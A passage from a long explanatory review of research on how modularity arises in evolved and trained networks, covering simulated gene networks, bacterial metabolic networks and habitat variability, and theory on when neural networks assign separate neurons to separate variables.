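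Multiplication can also shrink weights on average. For example, if factors of 0.5 and 1.5 are equally likely, applying one of each leaves 0.75 of the original weight. Friedlander and colleagues got the same results with a symmetric rule, under which halving a weight was as likely as doubling it, so the results don't depend on this asymmetry.

They then evolved networks with a hidden layer. As in the copying network, the product of two weight matrices had to equal a goal matrix G. When mutations multiplied, evolution found solutions with as many near-zero weights as possible. Friedlander and colleagues proved that if G is an invertible matrix with D rows and D columns, k of whose entries are zero, the largest possible number of zeros in the two weight matrices together is

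D² − D + k

The copying network's goal matrix is 2 × 2 and has two zeros, so its two weight matrices can have at most 4 − 2 + 2 = 4 zeros in total. An invertible 2 × 2 matrix can have at most two zeros, so to reach this maximum each weight matrix must have exactly two. Both are then diagonal if the hidden neurons are listed in the right order. Mutations that multiply weights therefore lead to the modular solution. When mutations added to the weights instead, the simulations produced mixed solutions.

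In these simulations, the pattern of modules comes from the task. When G consists of blocks, both weight matrices develop the same blocks. If G has no zeros, multiplicative mutations still remove some connections, but the network does not split into separate modules. The hidden neurons also separate when G has blocks, unlike in the solvable model with changing goals.

If selection is too strict, populations can't escape non-modular solutions. In successful runs, fitness often stayed level for a long time and then jumped. Modularity often fell briefly during the jump before recovering. Additive mutations can also produce sparse networks if weights cannot be negative. This restriction rules out the mixed copying networks, for example, because each of them needs at least one negative weight.

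Friedlander and colleagues argue that multiplication is the more realistic rule for living things. A mutation typically changes the energy with which molecules bind, and the energy changes from several mutations roughly add up. Interaction strength depends exponentially on this energy, so the effects on strength multiply. Ordinary gradient descent adds its steps to the weights, and a step doesn't shrink merely because the weight is small, so it lacks this reason to keep weak connections weak.

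### One gene network with several patterns

A fixed goal can also favour modules directly if it requires one network to perform several partly similar tasks. For example, cells in different parts of an animal carry the same genes but activate different sets of them. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (Espinosa-Soto and Wagner, 2010) examines how a gene network might acquire a new activity pattern while keeping an old one.

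Each network has ten genes, which are either active (+1) or inactive (−1). A gene can activate another gene, repress it or have no effect on it. At each step, a gene becomes active if the sum of the influences it receives is positive. This repeats until the network's activity settles into a stable pattern, which might correspond to a type of cell. To score a network, the simulation started it from many slightly disturbed versions of a target pattern and measured how closely it returned to the target.

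For 500 generations, selection favoured networks that could produce pattern I. For the next 1,500, it favoured networks that could produce both pattern I and pattern II, each from its own starting conditions. Five genes had the same state in both patterns, and the other five had opposite states. Modularity rose in most of the 200 populations. In one example, Q rose from 0.18 to 0.39, with the five constant genes in one module and the five switching genes in another. In further runs, modularity stayed high for at least 10,000 generations with no change of goal.

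Espinosa-Soto and Wagner attribute the result to interference between the two sets of genes. In pattern I, a gene receives a total influence p from the constant genes and q from the switching genes. In pattern II, every switching gene has the opposite state, so the gene's total input changes from p + q to p − q. A constant gene keeps its state only if p is larger than q in absolute size, and a switching gene changes its state only if q is larger. Each gene therefore has to receive most of its influence from its own set, and connections between the sets interfere with this.

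The same arithmetic explains a control in which all ten genes switched. The whole input then changes sign along with the pattern, so, apart from ties, any network that can hold pattern I can also hold pattern II, and separating the genes has no advantage. Every population in this control learned both patterns, but modularity did not rise, and it did not rise with a single pattern either.

Adding a third pattern divided the genes into smaller sets that changed together, and the networks developed more modules to match. When a new pattern combined states that existing modules could already produce, populations evolved it much faster than they evolved a random pattern.

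This is the best evidence in this group of simulations that a fixed goal can favor modules that match the goal's structure. It is still unclear why the genes separated when the retina networks, whose two sub-tasks also vary independently, did not. A likely reason is that the goal specifies the state of every gene, so the model has no hidden neurons that could mix information from both sets and still leave the outputs correct, as the copying network's hidden neurons can.

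### Sparse networks and high scores

A connection cost makes networks sparse, and sparseness alone can raise Q. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* (Espinosa-Soto, 2018) found that random networks of ten nodes had an average best Q of 0.28 with 20 connections and 0.14 with 50. The paper therefore used a normalised score, which measures how many standard deviations an evolved network's Q is above the average of its random baseline.

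When selection favored only one gene activity pattern, making the networks sparser did not raise this score, which stayed slightly below zero. With two patterns, the score rose from about −0.1 to 2.6 in networks with around 30 of the 100 possible connections, and from about 0.1 to 1.3 in networks with around 70. Sparseness was therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for modules, but it strengthened the effect of selecting for two patterns.

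Clune and colleagues did not normalise the Q scores in their connection-cost results this way. They found that random networks with low connection costs tend to be more modular, whatever their performance. Sparseness alone may therefore explain part of the rise in Q from 0.18 to 0.42, and also the rise on the task that doesn't separate. It is much less likely to explain the pairs of neurons that solved the two sub-tasks perfectly.

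### Why modular networks remain rare

Specialisation does not lead to modules in every model of gene networks. Shin and MacCarthy (2015), in *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, reproduced the effect with Espinosa-Soto and Wagner's model, but it disappeared in variants that borrowed features from Shin and MacCarthy's own model, in which hosts and parasites evolve in response to each other. They concluded that modularity evolves only under very specific conditions, and suspect that the most important is the kind of disturbance the networks face. Continuous interaction strengths probably do not explain the disappearance, since Espinosa-Soto later found the same effect with them. He also found that modularity rose more when the starting activity was disturbed more often, though it rose somewhat without any such disturbance.

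Shin and MacCarthy also tried Kashtan and Alon's alternating logic goals in their own kind of gene network, and again modularity did not increase. This is only weak evidence against the claim that changing goals increase modularity, because the populations never averaged more than 12 correct answers out of 16 on either goal. There may have been little selection for modules that handle parts of a task in networks that had not solved the task.

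Even in Espinosa-Soto and Wagner's model, modular networks do not take over the population. *Why Don't the Modules Dominate?* (Qin, Gedeon and McKay, 2018) tested this model with standard versions of simulated evolution, running each 40 times. Q was calculated for the division into constant and switching genes, so a completely divided network with equal halves scores 0.5. The final score depended heavily on how selection worked, averaging 0.34 in one version but 0.27 when the ten best networks always survived unchanged. Stronger competition for reproduction also lowered the score. Evolution seems to miss modular networks when selection quickly narrows the population to the best networks found so far.

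Qin and colleagues then took two networks from each run: the least modular of the fittest networks and the fittest of the most modular ones. The first group had an average Q of 0.17 but a slightly higher fitness, 0.950 against 0.948. Longer runs with 15 genes and seven patterns gave a similar result. The researchers then deleted every connection between the two sets of genes in the 40 fit but non-modular networks. Fitness increased in 24 cases, producing modular networks that were fitter than any that evolution had found in the same run, even though they were only a few deletions away. This suggests that the fitness difference between the two groups, which looks like modularity overhead, has a different explanation.

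Fitness usually rose steadily as the researchers deleted the connections one at a time, and the mutation rule favoured deletions at that density. Evolution still did not follow this sequence of deletions, and Qin and colleagues suspect that noisy fitness measurements were the reason. The simulation measured fitness on 75 randomly disturbed starting patterns and drew new ones every generation, so a small improvement could look like a loss.

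However, removing the noise by using the same disturbed patterns for a whole run lowered both fitness and modularity. Populations got stuck on plateaus where neighbouring networks were no fitter, and random fluctuations in fitness apparently help populations leave these plateaus. Qin and colleagues do not have a full explanation, but their deletions show that evolution can fail to find a modular network even when it is fitter and nearby.

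## Evidence from living organisms

Biologists have tested the predicted link between changing environments and modularity mainly in bacterial metabolism, the network of chemical reactions that turns nutrients into energy and new cell material. Enzymes drive nearly all of these reactions and genes encode the enzymes, so researchers can reconstruct much of a species' network from its genome. The first comparison of these reconstructed networks supported the prediction, but the result disappeared when the data improved.

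### Bacteria ranked by habitat

Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2007), in *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, sorted 117 species into six classes and ranked the classes by how much conditions in each habitat vary:

| Rank | Habitat | Species |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most constant) | Always in or on a host | 35 |
| 2 | Specialised places, such as hot vents in the sea floor | 5 |
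| 3 | Fresh water or sea water | 4 |
| 4 | Free-living, but often in a host | 42 |
| 5 | Several different kinds of environment | 28 |
| 6 (most variable) | Soil | 3 |

They checked this ranking against the share of each species' genes that encode transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on and off. These proteins are useful mainly when conditions change, and the share of genes encoding them increased with rank.

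The networks came from KEGG, a public database of biochemical reactions. Each node is a metabolite, a molecule that reactions produce or use up, and a connection joins two metabolites if a reaction turns one into the other. Parter and colleagues left out water, ATP and a few other molecules, which take part in so many reactions that they would connect almost everything. To compare networks of different sizes, they normalised the modularity score:

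Qₘ = (Q − Q_rand) / (Q_max − Q_rand)

Here Q_rand is the average score of random networks with the same degrees, and Q_max is an estimate of the highest possible score.

Modularity rose with habitat variability (correlation 0.63). In species from variable habitats, most modules corresponded to a single metabolic function, such as making amino acids, whereas modules in species from constant habitats usually mixed several.

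It is less clear how much of this was due to network size, since species in variable habitats also tend to have larger networks. When Parter and colleagues cut every network down to 60 metabolites, the correlation was still 0.59. When they instead removed the effect of size statistically, the correlation fell to 0.24 but remained significant (p = 0.02).

Two related bacteria show how a constant habitat could remove a module. *E. coli* moves between its mammalian hosts and the outside world, while *Buchnera* lives inside aphids and supplies them with amino acids. *E. coli* makes the compound AICAR by two separate pathways, one that also makes the amino acid histidine and one that makes purines, which are components of DNA. When its surroundings supply histidine or purines, it can turn down the pathway it doesn't need. *Buchnera* has to make histidine all the time, so its purine pathway can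 use the AICAR from histidine production, and the two pathways have partly merged. This resembles the simulations in which modules decayed once the goal stopped changing, although it is only one example.

### The same comparison with more reactions

In 2007, researchers had not yet identified many of the reactions in these species. Takemoto (2013), in *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?*, repeated the comparison on 115 bacteria from the original set, using the same habitat classes. The rank correlation between habitat variability and modularity was 0.31 (p = 0.0008) with an older version of the reaction data and −0.03 (p = 0.78) with the updated version. Since the species and the method were the same both times, the original correlation probably resulted from missing reactions.

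After the update, the median network had 48% more metabolites and 62% more connections, and the networks of host-dependent bacteria grew the most. In these bacteria, the new connections usually came with new metabolites, as parts of pathways entirely missing from the old data. In species from more variable habitats, a larger share of the new connections joined metabolites that were already in the network.

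The two triangles from the first section have a Q of 0.36. Adding a second connection between them lowers Q to 0.25, but attaching a third triangle by a single connection raises it to 0.48. Similarly, updating a metabolic network can blur its modules by connecting existing metabolites, or add modules by adding new pathways. Takemoto suggests that the update therefore lowered modularity mainly in species from variable habitats, which removed their apparent lead. He calls this explanation speculative, but it fits the data reasonably well, since modularity tended to fall more in species where a larger share of the new connections joined existing metabolites (rank correlation −0.56).

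In the old data, species that had recently acquired more genes from other organisms had more modular networks, as one might expect from Sun and Deem's model, where swapped segments became modules. This correlation also weakened with the updated data, falling from 0.41 to 0.15, and was no longer significant.

Takemoto then looked at growth conditions in 383 bacterial species. Species that need oxygen were slightly less modular than those that can live without it, and species that thrive in extreme heat were less modular than the rest. Oxygen allows additional reactions, which may connect parts of the network that used to be separate. Many enzymes stop working in extreme heat, and losing their reactions may break up dense groups. These differences were small, and about 93% of the species prefer moderate temperatures, so growth conditions do not explain much of the variation among bacteria.

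Temperature seems to matter more than habitat variability in archaea, single-celled organisms that form a separate domain of life. Takemoto and Borjigin (2011), in *Metabolic Network Modularity in Archaea Depends on Growth Conditions*, studied 45 species whose preferred temperatures range from 23 to 106°C. Species that prefer higher temperatures tended to have less modular metabolic networks, and habitat variability made no significant difference. Only four of the species live in several kinds of environment, so the study is weak evidence against an effect of habitat.

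Takemoto does not rule out that variable habitats promote modularity. He argues that the six classes may not reflect how much natural habitats vary, and that the data on gene transfer cover only recent transfers. The updated database is also incomplete, so adding missing reactions could change the result again.

### Enzymes instead of metabolites

The result also depends on how researchers draw the network. In *Convergent evolution of modularity in metabolic networks through different community structures*, Zhou and Nakhleh (2012) analysed 1,021 species and drew each species' metabolic network in several ways. They found no clear association between modularity and habitat variability when the nodes were metabolites. When the nodes were enzymes, connected if one enzyme's product is another's starting material, modularity increased with habitat variability, much as Parter and colleagues had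 reported.

The number of enzymes increased in the same way, though, and had a rank correlation of 0.85 with modularity even after normalisation. Zhou and Nakhleh therefore grouped species with similar numbers of enzymes. Of the 16 groups with enough species for a comparison, only 4 showed a significant effect of habitat. Most of the association between habitat and modularity in enzyme networks thus seems to come from network size.

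One comparison did not fit this explanation. Bacteria that can live with or without oxygen were more modular than those that always need it, although the two kinds did not differ significantly in their number of enzymes. This is some evidence that flexible species are more modular. But the effect of oxygen is hard to interpret. In Zhou and Nakhleh's enzyme networks, bacteria that need oxygen were more modular than those that live without it, while in Takemoto's metabolite networks they were less modular.

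### Random metabolisms that must live on many nutrients

Living species differ in size, ancestry and growth conditions as well as habitat. *Environmental versatility promotes modularity in genome-scale metabolic networks* (Samal, Wagner and Martin, 2011) avoided these differences by generating random metabolisms on a computer. Each had 831 reactions, as many as the paper's model of *E. coli*, chosen from 2,902 known reactions. The program repeatedly made a small change to a metabolism and kept the change only if the metabolism could still make everything a cell needs to grow. It had to do this on every carbon source (a sugar, for example) in a list, supplied one at a time. The number of sources on the list varied from 1 to 89.

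Samal and colleagues defined a module without Q, as a group of reactions whose rates, or fluxes, can change only in fixed proportion to one another. Suppose one reaction turns A into B, another turns B into C, and no other reaction makes or uses B. The two reactions must then run at the same rate, because otherwise B would pile up or run out. The reactions in a longer unbranched chain also belong to one module, as do those in some pathways with branches or loops.

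Metabolisms that could sustain life on more carbon sources had more modules and more reactions in modules. Size can't explain this, because every metabolism had the same number of reactions. The additional modules were mostly close to the nutrients. For example, one was a chain of four reactions that processed the sugar fucose, and another did the same for rhamnose.

Nothing in the procedure rewarded modularity, and the list of carbon sources did not change while the program ran. Samal and colleagues conclude that modularity can be a by-product of versatility, because most of the metabolisms that can live on many nutrients happen to be modular. In the copying task, by contrast, nearly all of the solutions were mixed. The results probably differ because chemistry restricts the options. A neuron can add any two inputs in any proportion, whereas a reaction that breaks down fucose can't be adjusted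 to break down a bit of rhamnose as well.

This result can hold even though the correlation across species does not. Samal and colleagues varied only the number of usable nutrients, and a habitat class is at best a rough guide to that number. They also measured modularity differently. A chain of four reactions is a perfect module by their definition, but a chain is sparse, and Q favours dense groups. Zhou and Nakhleh found that Q even rises with the length of a simple chain, although a longer chain is no more modular in any useful sense. In *E. coli*, the groups that maximise Q did not match known biochemical pathways one to one, whereas half of the 100 coupled modules that Samal and colleagues found contained only reactions from a single pathway. A species could therefore gain a functional module for each new nutrient without any clear change in Q.

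The model supports a limited version of the hypothesis, in which separate inputs lead to separate parts near the inputs. It provides little evidence about the shared reactions further in. *E. coli* had more reactions in modules than about 97% of the random metabolisms that could live on all 89 carbon sources, so versatility on these sources does not fully explain its modularity. Past selection for modular designs may have contributed, but so may *E. coli*'s ability to use various sources of nitrogen and sulphur, which the model left out.

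Metabolism as a whole may be less separable than its wiring suggests. *Alleles of a gene differ in pleiotropy* reports simulations of which cell components each gene helps to produce. Grouping genes with the components they affect gave a Q of 0.235 for *E. coli* and 0.197 for yeast. Both scores were higher than those of all 10,000 randomly rewired versions. The metabolite networks in Takemoto's reanalysis had a raw Q of about 0.8, although scores from such different graphs are not strictly comparable.

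### Modules that nobody selected

Kashtan and colleagues, in their paper on extinctions, divide explanations of biological modularity into two classes. Either modules give organisms an advantage, or they arise as a side effect of how evolution works. The best-known explanation of the second kind is gene duplication. Sometimes a cell copies a gene by accident and passes both copies on. At first, the two resulting proteins interact with the same partners, and later mutations remove some of these interactions. *In Search of the Biological Significance of Modular Structures in Protein Networks* models this by copying a random node with all its connections and then deleting some of the duplicate connections, until the two nodes share 90% of their connections. Repeating this many times tends to create groups of nodes with many partners in common, whether or not the groups are useful.

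Ricard Solé and Sergi Valverde argued in 2008 that modules in networks of interacting proteins can arise without changing goals. Takemoto notes that their results were only qualitative and did not cover metabolism, but he had also built a growth model of metabolic networks that reached realistic levels of modularity without changing goals. Such models don't rule out a role for selection, but they show that a high Q in an organism need not be an adaptation. *In Search of the Biological Significance of Modular Structures in Protein Networks* reports that real protein networks were significantly more modular than randomly rewired ones, but that the modules in the real networks had little biological significance. One would expect this if the modules were a side effect.

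Gene duplication probably matters less in bacteria than in animals. *Current Understanding of the Formation and Adaptation of Metabolic Systems* (Takemoto, 2012) explains that bacteria have few duplicated metabolic enzymes and expand their metabolism mostly by acquiring genes from other organisms.

Selection can also produce modules in a constant environment, for instance when it penalizes connections, as in the work of Clune and colleagues. *Emergence and maintenance of functional modules in signaling pathways* (Soyer, 2007) simulated a cell that had to respond differently to two signals but started with a single receptor for both. Under constant selection, the pathway readily split into two, one for each signal. These modules matched the task, but they lasted only as long as mutations rarely created new interactions between existing proteins. This condition may well hold in metabolism,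 because evolution rewires metabolic networks more slowly than other cellular networks. Kashtan and Alon's simulations, by contrast, relied on rewiring.

Even a reliable correlation between habitat and modularity would not show which causes which. Zhou and Nakhleh point out that modular species may adapt more easily and therefore spread into more habitats. The two effects could also reinforce each other. Species that move into a host also lose many genes they no longer need. The eight insect-dwelling bacteria that Zhou and Nakhleh examined had at most 366 enzymes each and unusually low modularity. Gene loss could explain that low modularity.

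### Variable habitats and recombined goals

These comparisons test the theory only indirectly, because a variable habitat need not recombine fixed sub-goals, and random changes produced no modules in Kashtan and Alon's simulations. Making histidine is a plausible sub-goal for a bacterium, because its surroundings sometimes supply histidine and sometimes don't, more or less regardless of what else they contain. But a change in temperature affects nearly every enzyme at once, so the theory gives no reason to expect modules in a habitat with large temperature swings, even though it would rank as highly variable. Recombination may not be necessary, however. Goodman and Feldman (2016), in *Stochastically varying environments promote evolution of modularity and hierarchy*, reported that random variation increased modularity in simulated bacterial metabolisms.

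*Habitat variability does not generally promote metabolic network modularity* (Takemoto, 2015) compared the metabolic networks of 11 fly species and 14 mammal species, measuring habitat variability by the range of climates in which each species lives. Modularity did not generally increase with habitat variability in either group. The only positive correlation that remained after correcting for shared ancestry was in the enzyme networks of flies, where the share of duplicated genes predicted modularity better than habitat variability did. But a species can occupy many climates while each of its populations stays in one, much like the simulated lineages that rarely moved to a new place.

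Experimenters could avoid these problems by choosing the goals themselves and letting microbes evolve in the laboratory. Published experiments with changing conditions have mostly addressed other questions. *Fluctuating Environments Maintain Genetic Diversity through Neutral Fitness Effects and Balancing Selection* measures genetic diversity in yeast. *Emerging Adaptive Strategies Under Temperature Fluctuations in a Laboratory Evolution Experiment* examines whether *E. coli* evolves into generalists or specialists. Temperature is also a poor choice for testing the theory. No laboratory experiment seems to have tested whether recombined goals make a metabolic network more modular. Such an experiment might have to run for a long time because metabolic connections change slowly.

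## Theory of when separate variables get separate neurons

Biologists can rarely isolate one of the many things that could make a bacterium modular, but some artificial networks are simple enough to work out mathematically which version is best and check whether it is modular. *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu et al., 2024) analyzes a relative of the copying network from the first section in this way. It finds that the best network gives each variable its own neurons if enough combinations of the variables' extreme values occur in the data, and mixes the variables otherwise.

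### The energy argument

Their network is a linear autoencoder, which has to reproduce its inputs, called sources, at its outputs without any nonlinear function in between. It has more hidden neurons than sources, and each hidden neuron can add a constant, its bias, to its activity. Unlike in the copying network, this activity cannot be negative. The best network copies its inputs perfectly with the least energy, which Dorrell and colleagues define as the average squared activity of the hidden neurons plus λ times the sum of the squared weights.

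These conditions are modeled on the brain, where firing rates can't be negative and activity uses energy. They also have rough equivalents in machine learning. A ReLU keeps activity from going negative, and many engineers penalize squared weights, which is called weight decay.

Suppose a hidden neuron mixes two sources, so that its activity is

z = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + b

If both sources average zero and are uncorrelated, the cross terms vanish when we average z² over the data. With v₁ and v₂ as the variances of the sources, the neuron's energy is

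w₁²v₁ + w₂²v₂ + b²

Two separate neurons with the same weights, w₁s₁ + b₁ and w₂s₂ + b₂, use a total of

w₁²v₁ + w₂²v₂ + b₁² + b₂²

The only difference is in the biases, so the mixed neuron uses less energy when b² < b₁² + b₂².

A bias only keeps activity from going negative, so the most efficient bias exactly offsets the most negative value that the rest of the sum takes in the data. Suppose both weights are positive. If the two sources sometimes reach their lowest values together, the mixed neuron needs a bias of b₁ + b₂, whose square is always larger than b₁² + b₂². If the low values never coincide, a smaller bias is enough, and mixing may be more efficient.

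One mixed neuron can't encode two variables by itself, so it needs a second neuron, as in the copying network's sum-and-difference code. Dorrell and colleagues proved that, for a given strength of the hidden signals, the weight penalty is lowest when the sources' directions in the hidden activity are at right angles. They are at right angles both in that code and when each variable has its own neuron, so the weight penalty favours neither, and λ does not appear in the final condition.

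The argument depends on activity being non-negative. Without that restriction, no neuron needs a bias, and the mixed code uses as much energy as the separate one. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) had already shown that statistically independent variables get separate neurons when activity is non-negative and energy use is penalized. The later theory covers variables that depend on each other.

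### Cutting the corners off a square

Suppose two sources, s₁ and s₂, each range from −1 to 1, and the data fill the square evenly. We then cut off the four corners by removing every point where |s₁| + |s₂| is larger than some number c. When c is 2, the square stays whole. The sources remain uncorrelated whatever c is, because we cut all four corners equally.

In the separate code, each neuron needs a bias of 1, so the squared biases add up to 2. In the mixed code, one neuron carries (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and the other carries (s₁ − s₂)/√2. Neither quantity falls below −c/√2, so each neuron needs a bias of c/√2, and the squared biases add up to c².

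| Largest value of c in the data | Squared biases, separate code | Squared biases, mixed code | Cheaper code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (full square) | 2 | 4 | Separate |
| 1.5 | 2 | 2.25 | Separate |
| 1.3 | 2 | 1.69 | Mixed |

The threshold is √2, or about 1.41. The variables are dependent at both 1.5 and 1.3, since a value of s₁ close to 1 rules out large values of s₂, but the best network separates them in one case and mixes them in the other.

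To cover correlated sources and unequal weights, Dorrell and colleagues derived a general condition. For two sources with their averages subtracted, the best network uses separate neurons if and only if

[min(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂)]² + 2w₁w₂⟨s₁s₂⟩ > w₁²m₁² + w₂²m₂²

for every pair of non-zero weights. Here m₁ and m₂ are the lowest values of the two sources, and ⟨s₁s₂⟩ is the average of their product, which is zero if they are uncorrelated. (If a source's lowest value is further from zero than its highest, we first reverse its sign.) The left side is the squared bias of the mixed neuron with a correction for correlation, and the right side is the squared biases of the two separate neurons. If even one pair of weights violates the inequality, the best network mixes the sources at least partly. With more than two sources, the condition has the same form but more terms.

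The condition also has a geometric form. Let F be the matrix

F = [[m₁², −⟨s₁s₂⟩], [−⟨s₁s₂⟩, m₂²]]

The points y with yᵀF⁻¹y = 1 usually form an ellipse. The best network separates the sources exactly when this ellipse lies inside the convex hull of the data, the shape of a rubber band stretched around the data points. Each pair of weights corresponds to a direction, and the inequality requires the hull to reach at least as far as the ellipse in every direction.

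In the example, F is the identity matrix, so the ellipse is a circle of radius 1, which the full square encloses. Cutting the corners at 1.5 leaves diagonal edges 1.06 from the centre, just outside the circle. Cutting them at 1.3 leaves the edges only 0.92 from the centre, so the hull crosses the circle and mixing the variables is better than separating them.

### Range independence

When all the corners are present, even a very strong correlation doesn't make mixing worthwhile. Suppose the data consist only of the four corners of the square, with (1, 1) and (−1, −1) each making up 49.5% of the data and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) each making up 0.5%. The correlation is 0.98, and s₁ − s₂ is zero for 99% of the data. But a neuron that encodes s₁ − s₂ has to stay non-negative when the difference is −2, which requires a bias of 2. Its energy is 0.04 for the signal plus 4 for the bias, or 4.04, while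 two separate neurons use 4 in total.

The combination (−1, 1) is tied with its mirror image as the rarest. Without it, the difference is never negative, so the neuron needs no bias and its energy falls from 4.04 to about 0.02. Removing this one point in 200 hardly changes the correlation, but mixing then takes far less energy.

Dorrell and colleagues call variables range independent if the extreme values of each occur together with the extreme values of the others, whatever their correlation. They proved that range-independent sources always get separate neurons in their network. Sources that are not range independent can also get separate neurons, as the square with its corners cut at 1.5 shows. They also extended the result to sources with several dimensions, such as positions on a circle, and to other measures of activity. One exception is a penalty on absolute activity instead of squared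 activity, under which some mixed codes may be penalized no more than the separate one.

*Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2022) had proposed a similar condition, factorised support, which holds if every combination of individually possible values is possible. Statistically independent variables have factorised support, but variables with factorised support can still be strongly correlated, so factorised support is a more realistic assumption about natural data than independence. In the first section's example of photographs, a horse on a grey road would be unusual but possible.

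The copying task is separable whatever the data, but whether the best network represents the two numbers in separate neurons depends on which pairs of values occur in the data.

### Tests on nonlinear networks

Dorrell and colleagues first checked the theory on linear autoencoders. The condition correctly predicted which of many datasets would lead to separate neurons, but a measure of statistical dependence did not. In one pair of datasets, a single data point determined whether the neurons mixed the sources.

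They then trained nonlinear networks, to which the proof doesn't apply. The simplest task was "what and where" regression, named after the brain's separate pathways for recognising objects and locating them. The network received an image of 81 pixels, divided into a three-by-three grid of regions, with one pixel switched on. It had to report which region the pixel was in ("where") and the pixel's position within that region ("what"), each as a number from 1 to 9. The network had one hidden layer of 25 ReLU neurons, with penalties on squared activity and squared weights.

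When all combinations of what and where were equally common, the hidden layer split into neurons for what and neurons for where. The split also appeared when the researchers replaced the single pixel with small letter-like shapes. Without the non-negativity and energy constraints, networks still learned the task, but their neurons responded to both variables, so separate outputs alone were not enough to produce separate neurons, even in this very separable task.

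The researchers then made the two variables dependent by removing a corner of the nine-by-nine grid of combinations, removing combinations along its diagonal, or duplicating examples along the diagonal. They measured separation by calculating how much information each neuron's activity carried about one variable once the other was known. At the same level of statistical dependence, removing the corner reduced separation much more than the other two changes did.

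Removing just one corner combination did not break the separation, and the linear example suggests why. If we rescale the numbers 1 to 9 to run from −1 to 1, they are 0.25 apart, so without the corner point the largest sum in that corner is 1.75, still well above √2. This comparison ignores the slight correlation that the removal creates.

The same pattern appeared in a nonlinear autoencoder with three sources and in a network trained on 12,288 computer-generated images that varied in six ways. The image network limited each hidden neuron to ten possible values and penalised large weights, but did not have non-negative activity. This suggests that other constraints that make individual neurons meaningful can have a similar effect, although three small experiments can't show how general the effect is.

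### Variables that change over time

Range independence also makes predictions about recurrent networks, which feed their hidden activity back into themselves at every time step. Dorrell and colleagues trained such networks to produce two regular waves. The networks represented the waves in separate neurons unless one frequency was a whole-number multiple of the other, in which case individual neurons mixed them.

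The waves cos(t) and cos(2t) illustrate the reason. Whenever cos(t) is at either of its extremes, 1 or −1, cos(2t) is at 1, so the corners (1, −1) and (−1, −1) are missing. If the ratio of the frequencies is irrational, the waves eventually come arbitrarily close to every combination of values. Dorrell and colleagues proved separation for irrational ratios and mixing for whole-number ratios. For other fractions, such as 3/2, they have a proof only for some cases, but their simulations showed separation.

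They also used the theory to explain two seemingly contradictory recordings from the entorhinal cortex, a brain area that tracks an animal's position. Butler and colleagues found that neurons continued to encode position separately from reward, while Boccara and colleagues found that neurons mixed the two. Position and reward were correlated in both experiments, so statistical independence can't explain the difference. But animals in Butler's experiment also searched for randomly placed rewards, so every combination of position and reward could occur, whereas the possible reward locations in Boccara's experiment stayed fixed for a whole day.

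To test this explanation, Dorrell and colleagues trained recurrent networks to track their position in a small simulated room and their distance and direction from a reward. In some rooms the reward could be anywhere, and in the others it was in one of two fixed places. The best networks kept the two variables separate as the share of rooms with fixed reward places increased, and mixed them only when all rooms were of this kind. This supports the explanation, although the simulation shares only some features with the animal experiments, and the recordings from those experiments were already known.

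A further simulation shows how researchers can mistake neurons that encode one variable for neurons that encode several. A network tracked three objects whose positions were range independent but correlated, and each neuron encoded only one object. An experimenter who knew about only two of the objects would find that the third object's neurons seemed to respond to both. The same could happen in an artificial network if a researcher overlooks a variable that the network tracks.

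### Rare combinations and overlapping inputs

Real networks make errors, so the theory can't be applied to them too literally. The rare corner (−1, 1) matters in the example above only because the network has to reproduce it perfectly. Dorrell and colleagues tested this with the four corners of a square, one of which appeared only 1% of the time. With a high penalty for errors, the best network kept the variables separate. With a lower penalty, the best network mixed them, which saved energy but caused an error on the rare corner. In practice, separation therefore probably depends on the range of combinations that occur often enough for errors on them to outweigh the energy saved by mixing.

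The theory also assumes that each source arrives on its own input, but one pixel in an image can depend on an object's colour, its position and the lighting. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) extends the theory to inputs that are linear mixtures of the sources. Each source then has its own direction in input space, and these directions can overlap. When they do, the penalty on weights favours overlap in the hidden layer too. This can make the best network mix sources that it would otherwise separate, or the reverse.

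Their condition still requires the data's convex hull to enclose an ellipse, but the ellipse's shape now depends on the overlap and on λ. We can apply it to two independent sources that fill the square evenly, the most favourable case in the original theory. If their input directions have equal length and λ is very small, the best network mixes the sources when the angle between those directions is less than about 41 degrees (a cosine above 0.75). Range therefore determines the outcome only if the sources' input directions are at or near right angles.

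Training also does not necessarily find the network with the lowest energy. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington proved that when there are more hidden neurons than data points, their problem is convex in the similarities between the activity patterns for different inputs, so any solution that is the best in its neighbourhood is the best overall. Most networks are trained on far more examples than they have neurons in a layer, but the result can still apply if the best solution uses few neurons.

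### Specialisation in built-in modules

Engineers can also build separate modules into a network and hope that each learns a different part of the task. In *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2023) studied when this works. They mathematically analyzed the whole course of training in linear networks with one hidden layer, so their results describe what gradient descent learns along the way as well as the end state.

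In one of their datasets, eight objects differ in size, shape and colour, each coded as −1 or 1. The network also receives eight identity inputs, one for each object, and only the current object's input is on. Some outputs depend only on the size, shape and colour features. Others are unique to each object, like a memorised routine for dealing with it.

A network could learn the feature outputs from the features alone, and would then need few examples. With three features, three examples are enough if none of them is redundant. Three randomly chosen objects are enough 57% of the time, four are enough 91% of the time, and five are always enough. Learning the complete mapping, including the unique outputs, requires all eight objects. Jarvis and colleagues call a network systematic if it learns the simpler part of the mapping in isolation and can therefore apply it to new objects.

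Ordinary networks never do this on datasets of this kind. Suppose one output should equal an object's size, which is 1 for large and −1 for small. The network can get the size from the size input or from the identity label, by memorizing each object's size. Gradient descent from small weights uses both. If the identity inputs have strength 1, training on all eight objects gives the size input a weight of 8/9 and each identity input a weight of 1/9 or −1/9. Together these weights produce the right answer for familiar objects, but the identity weights don't help with a new one.

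The mathematics of training shows that the network can't learn one route first and the other later. Training a linear network amounts to learning several patterns of correlation between inputs and outputs, called modes. The strength a of a mode at time t is

a(t) = a* / [1 − (1 − a*/a₀) exp(−2λt/τ)]

where a₀ is its initial strength, a* its final strength and τ a constant set by the learning rate. In this formula, λ is the strength of the correlation in the data, not the weight penalty. The curve stays nearly flat at first, then rises steeply and levels off, and modes with a larger λ rise sooner. The features and the identity label contribute to the feature outputs through the same mode, so the two routes grow in a fixed proportion throughout training.

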